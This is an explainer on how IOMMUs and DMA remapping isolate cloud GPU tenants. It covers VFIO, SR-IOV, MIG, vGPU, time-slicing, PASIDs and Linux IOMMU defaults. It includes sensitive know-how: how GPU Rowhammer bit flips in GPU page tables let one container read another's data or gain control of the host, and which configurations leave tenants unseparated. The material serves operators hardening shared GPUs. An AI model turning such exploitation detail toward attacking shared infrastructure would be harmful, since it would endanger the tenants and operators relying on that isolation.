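# IOMMU isolation and DMA remapping for shared GPUs: what the boundary protects and what it costs

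## How a GPU reaches host memory and what the IOMMU checks

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that sits between a computer's devices and its main memory. It translates the address in each memory request a device sends and blocks any request for memory that system software has not opened to that device. Cloud operators rely on it when they rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, because a single server may hold several GPUs and the data of several customers. The *host* is that server, including its processor, main memory, and operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). A *tenant* is a customer or user whose code and data the operator must keep apart from everyone else's on the same hardware.

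### Why a GPU uses DMA

A server GPU has its own memory, but nearly all the data it works on comes from elsewhere. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 GB of weights, which typically pass from disk into host memory and then into one or more GPUs before the model can answer requests. Each request then requires moving inputs to the GPU and results back. The CPU could copy all this data itself, but it would have little time for other work. With direct memory access (DMA), the driver (the privileged host software that operates the device) gives the GPU an address and a length, and the GPU reads or writes host memory without the CPU's involvement.

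Commands often travel the same way. *GPU virtual memory in WDDM 2.0*, from Microsoft's Windows display driver documentation, describes a shift towards hardware that takes work directly from ordinary programs and manages its own queues. Such a queue is often in host memory, where the program fills it and the GPU fetches from it. Some transfers happen without the program explicitly copying anything. NVIDIA's unified virtual memory gives the processor and the GPU one shared address space, and the driver moves pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) to whichever one accesses them. When GPU memory fills up, the driver evicts the least recently used pages to host memory (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The GPU's internal management processor also exchanges messages with the driver by DMA.

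Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation* sorts the host memory that a GPU needs into four kinds:

- buffers that the driver allocates for its own use
- memory that backs transfers to and from the GPU, or that the GPU's own page tables map
- space for saving part of the GPU's memory when the machine changes power state
- regions that the hardware or firmware has reserved

That is a long list, but it still amounts to a small part of what a server holds.

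The processor's memory management unit (MMU) confines each program to its own pages, but a device's DMA requests bypass the MMU. Without some other check, a GPU could read or overwrite any physical address it can express, including the operating system's code, the processor's page tables, encryption keys and the memory of another tenant's virtual machine. *Virtualizing IO through the IO Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* (Kegel, Blinzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the spyware FinSpy as an example of a deliberate DMA attack, and a buggy driver that programs the wrong location as an example of an accident.

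The operating system inside a virtual machine (the guest) uses "guest physical" addresses, which the hypervisor maps to different locations in real memory. If the guest gave those addresses to a GPU, the GPU would access the wrong memory. The hypervisor can correct every DMA operation in software, but Kegel and colleagues estimate that this often reduces performance by around 30%. It can also let the guest control the device directly and trust it not to misuse that access. This was roughly the position of the Xen hypervisor in 2006, when Ben-Yehuda, Mason and colleagues wrote in *Utilizing IOMMUs for Virtualization in Linux and Xen* that Xen had to treat any virtual machine with direct hardware access as trusted. They called this completely unacceptable for a company hosting several customers on one machine.

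### Translation and isolation

An IOMMU translates the memory addresses a device uses and checks whether the device may access them, but early hardware often did only one of these. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues compared several designs. AMD's GART, built for graphics cards, translated addresses inside a window and passed all others through unchanged. AMD's Device Exclusion Vector checked permissions without translating addresses, using one bit for each 4 KB page of physical memory (128 KB for 4 GB).

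Translation helps a device whose addresses are too short to cover all of memory. The older remedy was the bounce buffer, a reserved area of memory within the device's reach, from which the processor copies the data to its destination. Many GPUs have the same problem in machines with more than 1 TB of memory, because they can express only 40-bit addresses. Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping* describes how Windows gives such a GPU addresses below 1 TB, which the IOMMU then maps to physical memory anywhere in the machine. Isolation depends on which pages are mapped. An IOMMU can isolate a device without changing any addresses if it maps some pages to themselves and leaves out the rest, and it provides no isolation if its tables map all of memory, even when it translates addresses.

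Current server IOMMUs do both jobs. The main families are Intel's VT-d (Virtualization Technology for Directed I/O), AMD's IOMMU, which appears in Linux logs as AMD-Vi, and Arm's System Memory Management Unit (SMMU). The SMMU takes an incoming address and an identifier and looks up the physical address in translation tables (Psistakis, 2017, *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment*). Table formats and names differ between the three families, but the steps are similar enough that one example request can illustrate all three.

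### From a program's address to a request on the bus

When a program on an NVIDIA GPU reads input from host memory, it uses a virtual address, which the GPU's memory management unit looks up in the GPU's own page tables. These are separate from the processor's tables and the IOMMU's. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* describes the format for a GPU generation from 2016, which splits a 49-bit address across up to five levels of table. The final entry contains the page's address, separate bits for whether the entry is valid, whether the page is read-only, and whether unprivileged requests are blocked, and a two-bit field called the aperture.

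The aperture determines where the request goes. A value of 0 means the GPU's own memory, and 1 means the memory of a peer GPU. Values 2 and 3 mean system (host) memory, with or without hardware that keeps the data consistent with the processor's caches. NVIDIA's 2025 header file for the much newer Hopper chips, which Skeggs contributed to the Linux kernel, uses the same four values.

If the aperture field in the GPU page-table entry is 0, the request stays on the card and does not involve the IOMMU. If it is 2 or 3, the GPU sends a read or write request over PCI Express, the link between devices and the host, using the address in the entry. NVIDIA's format document labels this address as physical, but when the IOMMU is translating, it is an I/O virtual address (IOVA) that the operating system gave the driver and the driver wrote into the GPU's tables. On Linux, the driver gets the IOVA by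 calling a mapping function before the transfer and calls a matching unmap function afterwards, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *x86 IOMMU Support*.

### Device identity and domains

A request also carries a 16-bit number identifying its sender, which Intel's VT-d specification (2026) calls the source ID. It consists of an 8-bit bus number, a 5-bit device number and a 3-bit function number. A function is one addressable unit of a device, and a single card can have several. Engineers write the source ID for bus 7, device 0, function 0 as 07:00.0.

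The IOMMU uses this number to find the device's *domain*, the set of IOMMU page tables that defines which memory the device may reach. In VT-d's original table format, this takes two steps, described in the documentation for Project ACRN, an open-source hypervisor. A root table has 256 entries, one for each bus. Each bus's entry points to a context table, which has 256 entries, one for each combination of device and function. For the GPU at 07:00.0, the hardware reads entry 7 of the root table, then entry 0 of the context table, which holds the physical address of the domain's page tables. AMD's design uses a device table for the same purpose.

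Several devices can share a domain. Windows creates one domain for each *logical adapter*. GPUs linked to work as a unit count as one logical adapter, so they all have the same view of host memory. A hypervisor that gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU (device assignment) puts the GPU in a domain that covers the virtual machine's memory. It can set up the tables so that the IOVAs equal the guest's physical addresses. The guest's driver then works without modification, and the IOMMU translates guest physical addresses to real ones, which the hypervisor would otherwise do in software.

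The source ID identifies only a function on the bus. If two programs share a GPU with a single function, their requests carry the same source ID, so the IOMMU applies the same tables to both.

### The page-table walk

Once the IOMMU has the right tables, it looks up the address. Take the 48-bit IOVA 0x008080604567. Kegel and colleagues show the usual split of such an address into four indices of nine bits each and an offset of twelve bits:

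| Bits | Value | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| 47–39 | 1 | entry in the top table, which points to a third-level table |
| 38–30 | 2 | entry in the third-level table, which points to a second-level table |
| 29–21 | 3 | entry in the second-level table, which points to a last-level table |
| 20–12 | 4 | entry in the last-level table, which holds a physical page address |
| 11–0 | 1,383 (0x567) | byte within the page |

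The address is 1 × 2³⁹ + 2 × 2³⁰ + 3 × 2²¹ + 4 × 2¹² + 1,383. Each nine-bit index selects one of 512 entries, and the twelve-bit offset selects one of the 4,096 bytes in a 4 KB page. Suppose the last entry in the walk holds the physical page address 0x123456000 and permits reads and writes. The IOMMU adds the offset, 1,383 (0x567), to the page address and forwards the request to physical address 0x123456567.

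If the operating system maps the same region with a 2 MB page, entry 3 of the second-level table is marked as the end of the walk and holds the address of a 2 MB block of physical memory instead of a pointer to another table. The lookup then takes three steps instead of four. The nine bits that selected an entry in the last table become part of the offset, which is now 21 bits long and equals 4 × 4,096 + 1,383 = 17,767, or 0x4567. If the block starts at 0x140000000, the request goes to 0x140004567. VT-d also allows 1 GB pages, which end the walk one level earlier and leave 30 bits untranslated.

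Larger pages shorten the page-table walk and require fewer entries, but they make permissions coarser. Each entry gives the device access to 512 times as much memory, whether or not the buffer fills it.

The walk also gets much longer if a guest operating system keeps its own page tables for the device. Every pointer in those tables is a guest physical address, which the IOMMU has to translate through the hypervisor's tables before it can follow it. With four levels on each side, each guest level requires four host lookups plus a read of the guest entry, so the four guest levels take 20 reads. Translating the final guest physical address takes four more, for a total of 24, which Kegel and colleagues show in a diagram.

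### When an entry is missing or read-only

If entry 3 of the second-level table is empty, perhaps because the driver never mapped that buffer or has already unmapped it, the walk stops there. The IOMMU has no physical address for the request, so it blocks both reads and writes. If the walk reaches the last entry but that entry permits only reading, a read succeeds and a write fails.

In both failing cases the hardware records the fault and raises an interrupt to notify the host's software. The Linux documentation includes examples of the resulting log lines. In one, from an Intel machine, device 00:02.0, which is normally Intel's integrated GPU, attempted a DMA write to address 0x6df084000, and the reason given is "PTE Write access is not set" (a PTE is a page-table entry). The page may have been read-only or had no mapping at all. VT-d's original page-table format has no separate "present"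 bit, so an empty entry is one whose read and write bits are both clear, and a write to it produces the same message. An AMD example shows a page fault at address 0xffffc02000 from device 07:00.0 in domain 7. Such lines identify the device and the address it tried to reach, but an administrator needs other evidence to work out which program was behind the request.

When the IOMMU blocks a read, the GPU receives an error. A PCI Express memory write gets no reply even when it succeeds, so the GPU receives no error when the IOMMU discards a write, and it may continue as if the data had arrived.

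Some devices can recover from a missing entry by sending a page request. The IOMMU writes the request to a log in host memory and interrupts the processor. The operating system then brings the page into memory, fixes the table entry and issues a completion command, after which the device tries again. The device, the IOMMU and the operating system must all support this.

### Pinned memory, the IOTLB and interrupts

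Without that recovery path, the operating system has to keep every mapped page in place. Operating systems routinely move pages or swap them out to disk. If one did so while an IOMMU entry still pointed at the page, the GPU would keep writing to the old physical location, which might by then belong to someone else. *Pinning* the memory prevents this by barring the operating system from moving or swapping it for as long as a device may use it. In Windows, the mapping function that returns addresses for the GPU also guarantees that the pages behind them stay locked.

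Four memory lookups for every request would be slow, so the IOMMU caches recent results in the IOTLB (I/O translation lookaside buffer). A request whose page is already in the cache skips the walk. All the devices behind one IOMMU share its IOTLB (Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman, 2023, *IOTLB-SC*). Servers usually have several IOMMUs, and one of the test machines in *IOTLB-SC* had two processors with four IOMMUs each.

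When the operating system removes a mapping from the page tables, the old translation may remain cached in the IOTLB, and the device can keep using it. Before the host can safely reassign the page, it must send the IOMMU a command to discard the cached entry, send another if the device holds its own cached copy, and wait for the commands to finish.

Interrupts need separate treatment because modern devices raise them by writing to memory. The device writes a small value to a special address, and the value and address together determine which processor core receives which interrupt. *Data Structures*, a chapter of the RISC-V IOMMU specification, describes these messages as "simply memory writes". On Intel and AMD machines, they go to the addresses from 0xfee00000 to 0xfeefffff, which the IOMMU does not translate like ordinary memory. A tenant who controlled a GPU's DMA could therefore try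 to forge interrupts for the host or another virtual machine.

Interrupt remapping closes this gap. The host keeps a table of permitted interrupts, the device's write selects an entry, and the IOMMU delivers the interrupt that the entry describes. The hardware can also check the source ID against the entry. Remapping also saves time when the hypervisor moves a virtual machine to another core, because the hypervisor can redirect interrupts to the new core. Otherwise, the old core has to forward each interrupt, which Kegel and colleagues put at 5,000 to 10,000 processor cycles per interrupt.

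### Two checks, run by two parties

A GPU request for host memory goes through two lookups that differ in nearly everything that matters for security. They are easy to confuse because both involve a "memory management unit" and "page tables".

| | GPU's memory unit | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Location | inside the GPU | on the host, between PCI Express and main memory |
| Who fills the tables | the GPU driver | the host's operating system or hypervisor |
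| Where the tables lie | normally GPU memory | host memory |
| How it tells requests apart | by GPU context, usually one per process | by bus, device and function number |
| What it can refuse | access to GPU memory or to mapped host memory | access to host memory |

The first check stops one GPU program from accessing another's data. Lin and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's kernel driver allocates the tables and sets up a separate address space for each process, which the GPU's memory unit enforces. Intel's manual for its own GPUs describes a similar arrangement, in which the graphics driver normally sets up a mapping that is private to one GPU context. The IOMMU is not involved, and its tables contain nothing about GPU memory or the programs running on the GPU.

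On a machine with one operating system, the GPU driver and the code that manages the IOMMU both run with full privilege on the same host, so keeping their checks separate mostly guards against bugs and faulty hardware. With device assignment, the GPU driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, and the tenant can write any address into the GPU page tables. The hypervisor still controls the IOMMU tables, so every resulting request must match a mapping in the domain that the hypervisor built. The IOMMU also confines the GPU to that domain when the GPU page tables are wrong for another reason, such as the memory errors that Lin and colleagues induced in them, but it cannot restrict the GPU to a smaller part of the domain.

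The two lookups largely merge in one arrangement, the "IoMmu model" described in Microsoft's documentation. The GPU sends a program's address over the bus untranslated, together with a process address space identifier (PASID), and the IOMMU translates it with the same page table that the processor uses for that process. The operating system then manages the only tables involved, and the IOMMU can tell one process from another, though it still depends on the GPU to attach the right PASID to each request.

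## Which tenants the IOMMU separates, and the claim to be tested

The IOMMU selects page tables using the source ID on each request and, on some systems, a process identifier. It has no record of which tenant sent the request, so it separates two tenants only if their GPU work reaches the bus under different identifiers and the host has given those identifiers different page tables. The host can instead attach several identifiers to one domain, where they share tables, as it often does when one virtual machine has several GPUs.

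Clouds share GPUs in many ways, and product names are a poor guide to which of them meet this condition.

### A whole GPU for one virtual machine

On Linux, device assignment goes through VFIO (Virtual Function I/O), a kernel framework that lets an unprivileged program operate a device directly. Despite the name, it handles whole devices as well as virtual functions. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, a virtual machine with an assigned device is, for the host, just another such program. The setup takes four steps:

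1. The host detaches the GPU from its usual driver and attaches it to a generic one called vfio-pci.
2. The program that runs the virtual machine claims the GPU's IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices the system can isolate from all others. A group can have only one DMA owner at a time.
3. That program asks the kernel to map memory for the GPU, giving an address in its own memory, a length, an IOVA and the permissions. The documentation's example maps 1 MB at IOVA 0 for reading and writing.
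4. The guest boots, finds a GPU on its virtual bus and loads a normal GPU driver.

The first step can be awkward. Trifonov and Strumecki (2026), in *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*, describe how their GPU rental company, CloudRift, does it for NVIDIA cards. They stop every monitoring tool that has the GPU open, unload four NVIDIA kernel modules and then move the card to vfio-pci. A consumer card also contains an audio device (function 1, beside the GPU's function 0), which has to move too. When the virtual machine shuts down, they reverse the process.

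While the virtual machine runs, only the guest's NVIDIA driver operates the card. One domain covers the virtual machine's memory, and the IOMMU prevents the GPU from accessing the memory of the host or any other virtual machine. It does not separate programs inside the guest from one another.

### Virtual functions

Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV) lets one device appear on the bus as several. The device has a *physical function*, which the host controls, and *virtual functions*, which the host can assign to virtual machines. Microsoft's *Overview of Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV)*, which uses a network adapter as its example, explains that every physical and virtual function has its own requester ID (another name for the source ID). The IOMMU can therefore apply different tables to each function.

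AMD's Instinct GPUs work this way. Trifonov and Strumecki describe a host driver that stays attached to the physical function while a second component, the GPU Instance Manager, creates the virtual functions. An MI300X can have one, two, four or eight virtual functions. Each guest runs its own driver, so eight virtual machines on one card need eight domains, and the host has another for the physical function.

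Sharing the card in this way relies on the GPU to put the correct requester ID on each request, a dependence that whole-GPU assignment avoids. If a hardware or firmware fault made the GPU send one virtual machine's request under another's ID, the IOMMU would check the request against the wrong tables and could let it through. The host driver and the GPU are also responsible for splitting the GPU's own memory between the virtual functions.

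### NVIDIA's virtual GPUs and MIG partitions

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides a GPU among virtual machines. A manager runs on the hypervisor and a driver runs in each guest, with direct access to the GPU for work where speed matters. Each virtual GPU gets a fixed share of GPU memory. The virtual machines either take turns on the GPU's processors (time-slicing) or have processors of their own. For example, time-slicing can divide a 40 GB A100 into ten virtual GPUs of 4 GB each (NVIDIA, 2020).

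IOMMU isolation depends on which device function the host uses for each virtual GPU. On NVIDIA's Ampere cards (the 2020 generation, including the A100) and newer ones, the host builds each virtual GPU on a virtual function, according to Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization*. On older cards without SR-IOV, it builds them all on the physical function.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) provides dedicated processors by physically partitioning a GPU into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a chapter of the MIG manual, describes how MIG divides the same 40 GB A100 into eight 5 GB memory slices and seven processor slices. Each instance combines slices of both kinds and has its own path through the GPU's memory system, including the cache banks and memory controllers.

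MIG partitions the inside of the GPU. It does not, by itself, give the instances separate identities on the bus. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG lists three ways to deploy it, and the IOMMU separates different parties in each:

- On a server without virtual machines, one host driver manages all the instances, and containers use them. The requests all carry the GPU's source ID, so up to seven tenants share one domain.
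- A virtual machine can receive the whole GPU and partition it internally, with the same tools as on a physical server. It has one domain, and the IOMMU draws no line between the users of its instances.
- With vGPU, the host pairs each instance with a virtual function and assigns that function to a virtual machine. Each virtual machine can then have its own domain.

A customer who knows only that its work runs "on a MIG instance" therefore cannot tell whether the IOMMU separates it from the customer on the next instance. Red Hat says that MIG shares the GPU driver, while SR-IOV provides more complete isolation at the driver level. This contrast holds for MIG with containers but not for MIG with vGPU, which uses SR-IOV and gives each guest its own driver.

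### Virtual GPUs that exist only in software

Before GPUs had virtual functions, hypervisors could share a GPU by having the host driver divide it. *VFIO Mediated devices* (Jia and Wankhede, 2016) documents the Linux framework for this. The physical GPU's driver registers as a parent and creates *mediated devices*, which the hypervisor gives to virtual machines through the usual VFIO interface.

When a guest requests a transfer, the host driver takes the guest's address and calls a function that pins the page and returns its host physical address. The driver then makes the page available to the GPU. Every request leaves the card under the physical function's source ID, so the IOMMU tables for that ID must include pages from every virtual machine on the card. Only the host driver and the GPU page tables separate those virtual machines.

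A guest may be unable to tell a mediated device from a virtual function, because both can look like an ordinary GPU on its bus. On Ampere and newer cards, vGPU has used the mediated framework on top of virtual functions. In its 2020 brief on the A100, NVIDIA promises "full IOMMU protection" for virtual machines with virtual GPUs. This is plausible for the A100, because each virtual machine can have its own virtual function, but it cannot be true between virtual machines on an older card with a single source ID.

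### Two containers on one GPU

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel confines. All the containers on a server share that kernel and its GPU driver. Kubernetes, the most common software for placing containers on servers, can offer one GPU to several of them. In an example from NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a machine with four T4 GPUs advertises sixteen because the administrator has declared four replicas of each. The bus still has only four GPUs, so the IOMMU receives only four source IDs from them.

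The containers can take turns or run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). Since the Volta generation (2017), MPS has given each process its own GPU address space, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. An MPS server normally accepts one Linux user at a time. A multi-user mode removes that limit, but then every process appears to come from the root user. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, also from the MPS documentation, advises administrators to confirm before using this mode that isolation between users "can be safely disregarded".

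Lin and colleagues describe separate GPU page tables for each process, including processes that take turns on the GPU. These tables stop one process from addressing another's memory, but the processes still draw on one pool of GPU memory, with no hardware partition and no reserved share. This may be why NVIDIA and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* both warn that time-slicing provides no memory isolation between replicas. The IOMMU provides neither kind of isolation.

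For example, two customers' containers, A and B, might share the GPU at 07:00.0. When each container requests GPU access to a buffer in host memory, the driver pins the buffer and obtains an IOVA for it, say 0x10000000 for A's and 0x30000000 for B's. Both mappings go into the same domain, because the GPU has only one. The driver then writes each IOVA into the corresponding container's GPU page tables.

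Suppose one bit flips in B's GPU page table, changing the entry from 0x30000000 to 0x10000000. When B's program next reads its buffer, the GPU sends a read request for 0x10000000 from device 07:00.0. The IOMMU finds the GPU's domain, walks the tables and reaches a valid entry. It forwards the request, and B's program receives A's data. The host's log shows no fault, because the host had configured the IOMMU to let this GPU read that page.

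An attacker can cause such a flip deliberately. Lin and colleagues ran an ordinary GPU program on an RTX A6000, a card that cloud providers rent out. They used the program to flip bits in its own page tables and then read other processes' GPU memory.

The IOMMU still protects unmapped host memory from both containers. If the flipped bit had produced an address that the driver had never mapped, the IOMMU would have blocked the request. Adding a second domain would not protect the containers from each other, because one source ID selects one set of tables. Giving each container its own GPU would help, because the host could then assign each GPU its own domain, although a single kernel driver would still request the mappings for both.

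### A finer identity: the PASID

The PASID, the process identifier in the Windows "IoMmu model", can distinguish parties that share a source ID. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it is a 20-bit number that the device includes in its requests, which allows 1,048,576 possible values. In their talk *PASID Management in KVM*, Intel engineers Liu and Pan (2020) explain that the IOMMU translates addresses using the source ID and PASID together. The source ID leads to the device's table, where the PASID selects an entry that points to a set of page tables.

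If each container had its own PASID, the corrupted request from B would carry B's PASID. The IOMMU would look up 0x10000000 in B's tables, where the address would map to B's own memory or to nothing.

One of the two main uses of PASIDs is to let a device work directly in a process's address space. In the Windows model, for example, the operating system obtains a PASID for each process that uses the GPU. This separates processes from each other, but the GPU's access within a process is no longer limited to selected buffers.

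The other use is to divide one device among virtual machines without a virtual function for each. Liu and Pan describe Intel's version, in which the host driver gives every slice of the device a default PASID. Guests may also number their own processes, and two guests can pick the same number. In one of the talk's examples, both use 1, and the host converts these to 101 and 102. Without this conversion, a guest could put any number into a shared device and select another virtual machine's page tables.

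Both uses require support in the device, the IOMMU and the software. Liu and Pan discuss devices in general rather than GPUs in particular. According to NVIDIA's MPS documentation, the separation comes from GPU address spaces instead. Unless an operator can confirm that the IOMMU translates separately for each process, the safe assumption is that containers on one GPU share a domain.

### The arrangements compared

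The table assumes that the IOMMU is on and that the host gives each virtual machine its own domain where the hardware allows it.

| Arrangement | Who runs the GPU driver | Domains | Parties the IOMMU keeps apart | Parties it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU assigned to a virtual machine (VM) | the guest | one per VM | the VM, other VMs and the host | programs inside the VM, including users of MIG instances there |
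| Virtual functions, including vGPU on Ampere or newer, with or without MIG | the host, plus each guest for its own function | one per VM, plus the host's | the VMs and the host, as far as host memory goes | programs inside each VM |
| MIG instances used by containers | the host | one per GPU | the GPU and unmapped host memory | the containers |
| Mediated devices on a GPU without SR-IOV | the host, plus each guest for its virtual GPU | one per GPU | the GPU and unmapped host memory | the VMs that share the GPU |
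| Containers or processes under time-slicing or MPS | the host | one per GPU | the GPU and unmapped host memory | the containers or processes |
| PASID for each process or VM | the host, and sometimes each guest | one per process or VM | processes or VMs with different tables | code within one process or VM |

Software can display one GPU as two devices, so the number of GPUs it displays does not determine which row applies. In a listing in NVIDIA's MPS documentation, each B300 GPU appears as two devices with different names and serial identifiers but the same bus address.

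### Why the guest is exposed to its own GPU

When a virtual machine has a GPU or a virtual function, the hypervisor normally maps all of the virtual machine's memory for that device. The guest's driver can choose any page as a buffer and write that page's guest physical address into the GPU's tables without notifying the hypervisor, so every page needs a valid mapping in advance and the host has to pin all of the memory.

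If a virtual machine has 256 GB of memory on a server with 1 TB, its GPU can reach all 256 GB, even though the buffers in use at any moment may fill only a few gigabytes. It can't reach the other 768 GB, so the IOMMU protects the neighbouring tenants but not the guest itself. A program that gains control of the GPU's page tables, or a GPU that malfunctions, can overwrite the guest's kernel or read the keys of another program in the same guest.

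The hypervisor can reduce this exposure by giving the guest an emulated IOMMU, which the guest's kernel uses to restrict its GPU. This requires either the much longer nested page-table walk or extra work by the hypervisor whenever the guest changes a mapping.

"Tenant" is therefore a relative term. If a company rents one virtual machine and serves a thousand customers from it, the cloud operator counts the company as one tenant, and the IOMMU does not separate the customers from one another.

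### The claim and its six premises

Red Hat states the usual promise for device assignment: the GPU can access only the memory of its own virtual machine, and nothing that belongs to other virtual machines or the host. A more general version covers other arrangements and other kinds of data:

> A GPU used by tenant A behind an IOMMU cannot read or alter what belongs to tenant B or the host.

Two containers on one GPU share an IOMMU domain, so the IOMMU cannot support the part of the claim about tenant B. When the tenants have separate domains, the claim depends on six premises.

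1. The IOMMU is translating. A server can contain an IOMMU and run with it switched off, or with tables that let a device reach everything. VFIO even has a mode for machines without one, which the kernel developers label unsafe.
2. The IOMMU checks every request. Tables have no effect on traffic that takes another route or that the hardware accepts as already translated.
3. The tables map only the right pages, and only while the GPU needs them. If the host gives a page to tenant B before it has removed tenant A's old mapping, A's GPU has access to B's data.
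4. Mapped pages are harmless in hostile hands. The IOMMU checks where a write goes and ignores what it contains, so the software that later reads the page has to cope with any contents.
5. Everything of value lies behind the IOMMU. Tenant B's model weights may be in GPU memory, which A's work can reach without sending a request to the host.
6. Whoever writes the tables is trustworthy. The IOMMU enforces a malicious or mistaken mapping as faithfully as a correct one.

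The first two premises mean that the GPU can reach only the host memory its tables map. The third and sixth mean that the tables map none of B's memory, and none of the host's except pages the host chose to share. The fourth means that those shared pages are safe, and the fifth extends the conclusion from host memory to everything B and the host own.

The claim covers reading and altering data, not whether B's work keeps running. NVIDIA gives an example with MPS in which program A uses GPU 0, B uses GPUs 0 and 1, and C uses GPU 1. Even if every DMA request follows the rules, a fatal fault in A's work ends all three programs, including C, which shares no GPU with A.

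If a premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but an attacker also needs some control over the GPU's requests to exploit this. A tenant with an assigned GPU starts with a lot of control because its own driver writes the GPU's page tables. A tenant in a container must first find a flaw in the driver or the hardware to gain such control, but then faces a weaker boundary.

The fourth premise also differs between the two cases. An assigned GPU can write to memory that the guest's processor could already write to, and a sound hypervisor treats anything it reads from there as untrusted. When the host runs the GPU driver, some of the mapped pages belong to the driver, which may use their contents without checking them. Lin and colleagues corrupted such pages from the GPU with the IOMMU enabled, and their program gained full control of the host.

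## Whether the IOMMU is switched on and translating

The claim's first premise is that the IOMMU is translating the GPU's requests. An "enabled" setting on a configuration screen doesn't establish this, because two pieces of software control the hardware. According to Dolphin's *Enabling and Disabling IOMMU / VT-d*, a support page from a maker of PCI Express networking equipment, the IOMMU works only if both the firmware (the BIOS or UEFI code that starts the machine) and the operating system's kernel turn it on. Even then, the kernel can choose a mode that restricts nothing. An administrator who has seen the word "enabled" somewhere could be looking at any of four states:

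| State | What a GPU run by the host can reach | What happens with virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Off in firmware | all host memory it can address | VFIO refuses to assign the GPU, outside its unsafe mode |
| On in firmware, unused by the operating system | all host memory it can address | VFIO refuses to assign the GPU, outside its unsafe mode |
| On, in identity mode | all host memory it can address | an assigned GPU reaches only its virtual machine's memory |
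| On, with restricted mappings | the pages its driver has mapped | an assigned GPU reaches only its virtual machine's memory |

Even when the IOMMU restricts a device's mappings, firmware can list regions that the device must always be able to reach, for example so that a USB keyboard works before its driver loads. The operating system has to map those regions one-to-one. A sample Intel boot log in the Linux kernel documentation shows two such regions, of 12 KB and 10 MB.

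### Identity mode

In identity mode, the IOMMU doesn't translate the address a device sends, because it is already the physical address. Linux calls this mode passthrough. Device assignment is also called passthrough, but it has the opposite effect on what a GPU can reach. The boot options `iommu=pt` and `iommu.passthrough=1` both select identity mode (Dunlap, *iommu*, a 2026 revision of the kernel's list of boot options).

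The Linux kernel's build configuration describes the result for trusted devices as "unrestricted access to memory with minimal performance overhead". The kernel treats a device as untrusted mainly when it sits behind an external port, and it always translates requests from untrusted devices. A GPU in an internal slot normally counts as trusted, no matter which tenant's code it runs.

Identity mode is faster because it removes the work of updating page tables and clearing the IOTLB as drivers map and unmap buffers. A busy network card can cause a lot of this work. In a tuning guide for its Ethernet 800 network adapters, Intel (2026) therefore recommends `iommu=pt` on any host with VT-d enabled in the BIOS, and adds that virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d.

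The `iommu.passthrough` option changes only a device's *default domain*, which applies while a host driver operates the device. A GPU assigned to a virtual machine uses that machine's domain instead, so the IOMMU still translates its DMA. The Linux kernel change that introduced the option, *Allow default domain type to be set on the kernel command line*, was meant to let host traffic bypass the IOMMU for performance while reserving translation for subsystems such as VFIO that need it to isolate devices.

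The effect of identity mode therefore depends on who operates the GPU. A cloud that assigns whole GPUs loses little protection while its tenants are using them. On a container host, the host's driver operates the GPU, so a corrupted entry in a GPU page table could point to any page of the server's memory, not just those the driver has mapped. GPUs with virtual functions fall in between, because the physical function stays with the host driver and can reach all of the server's memory.

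When a virtual machine shuts down and the host takes its GPU back, the default domain applies to the GPU again. If the tenant had tampered with the card, identity mode would then give the card access to all of host memory.

### What Linux does by default

Linux's standard build configuration translates on every platform and uses identity mode only if someone selects it. It clears old IOTLB entries immediately on Arm but defers clearing them on Intel and AMD machines. Murphy, an Arm engineer who works on the kernel's IOMMU code, chose this timing for each platform in a 2021 patch, reasoning that a less isolated default that users might not notice was hardly worth the risk.

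The Linux kernel turns the IOMMU on automatically on AMD machines. On Intel machines, this depends on a build option, which the kernel's current configuration sets to "yes". A kernel built without the option needs `intel_iommu=on` at boot to turn the IOMMU on.

Distributions adopted the new Intel default at different times. In *Enable CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_DEFAULT_ON and CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_SCALABLE_MODE_DEFAULT_ON*, Righi asked Ubuntu to follow it and warned that some old machines with buggy firmware might no longer boot. Ubuntu's tracker lists the change as released for version 24.04 and marks the request for 22.04 as invalid, so an older Ubuntu server may still need the boot option. Proxmox, a virtualization platform, switched in version 8.2. In the Proxmox forum post *Why am I able to passthrough pcie devices without enabling IOMMU?*, WidePeepoHappy describes learning of the change after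 two GPUs and a solid-state drive worked inside virtual machines with no IOMMU option set.

In *iommu/amd*, a patch sent from the Chinese technology company Baidu in March 2026, Li proposed making identity mode the default on AMD machines without memory encryption. Li argued that translation slows networking and storage, that many manuals already recommend `iommu=pt`, and that Intel machines often run with the IOMMU off anyway. Murphy refused because the change would silently make AMD systems less secure, deferred clearing still provides nearly all of the IOMMU's protection, and users who want identity mode can already choose it.

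Li's remark about Intel doesn't match the current mainline default, but it is a useful warning that many production servers run older or custom kernels.

Some devices can be exempt from translation even on a machine that translates by default. A contributor to the forum thread *How to properly enable IOMMU on Linux?* recommends `amd_iommu=force_isolation` so that no device on an AMD machine is exempt, but reports that the option has caused black screens on newer AMD GPUs since Linux 6.13. Troubleshooting can also weaken isolation. For display problems with AMD integrated graphics, the kernel documentation suggests trying `iommu=pt`, which changes the default for every trusted device, including a GPU that tenants share. The equivalent suggestion for Intel, `intel_iommu=igfx_off`, affects only the integrated GPU.

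### "Disabled by default in BIOS"

The GPU Rowhammer attacks of 2026 corrupt GPU page tables to reach host memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, wrote that the first two attacks require a disabled IOMMU, "as is the default in BIOS settings". Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports the same and gives compatibility as the reason for the default.

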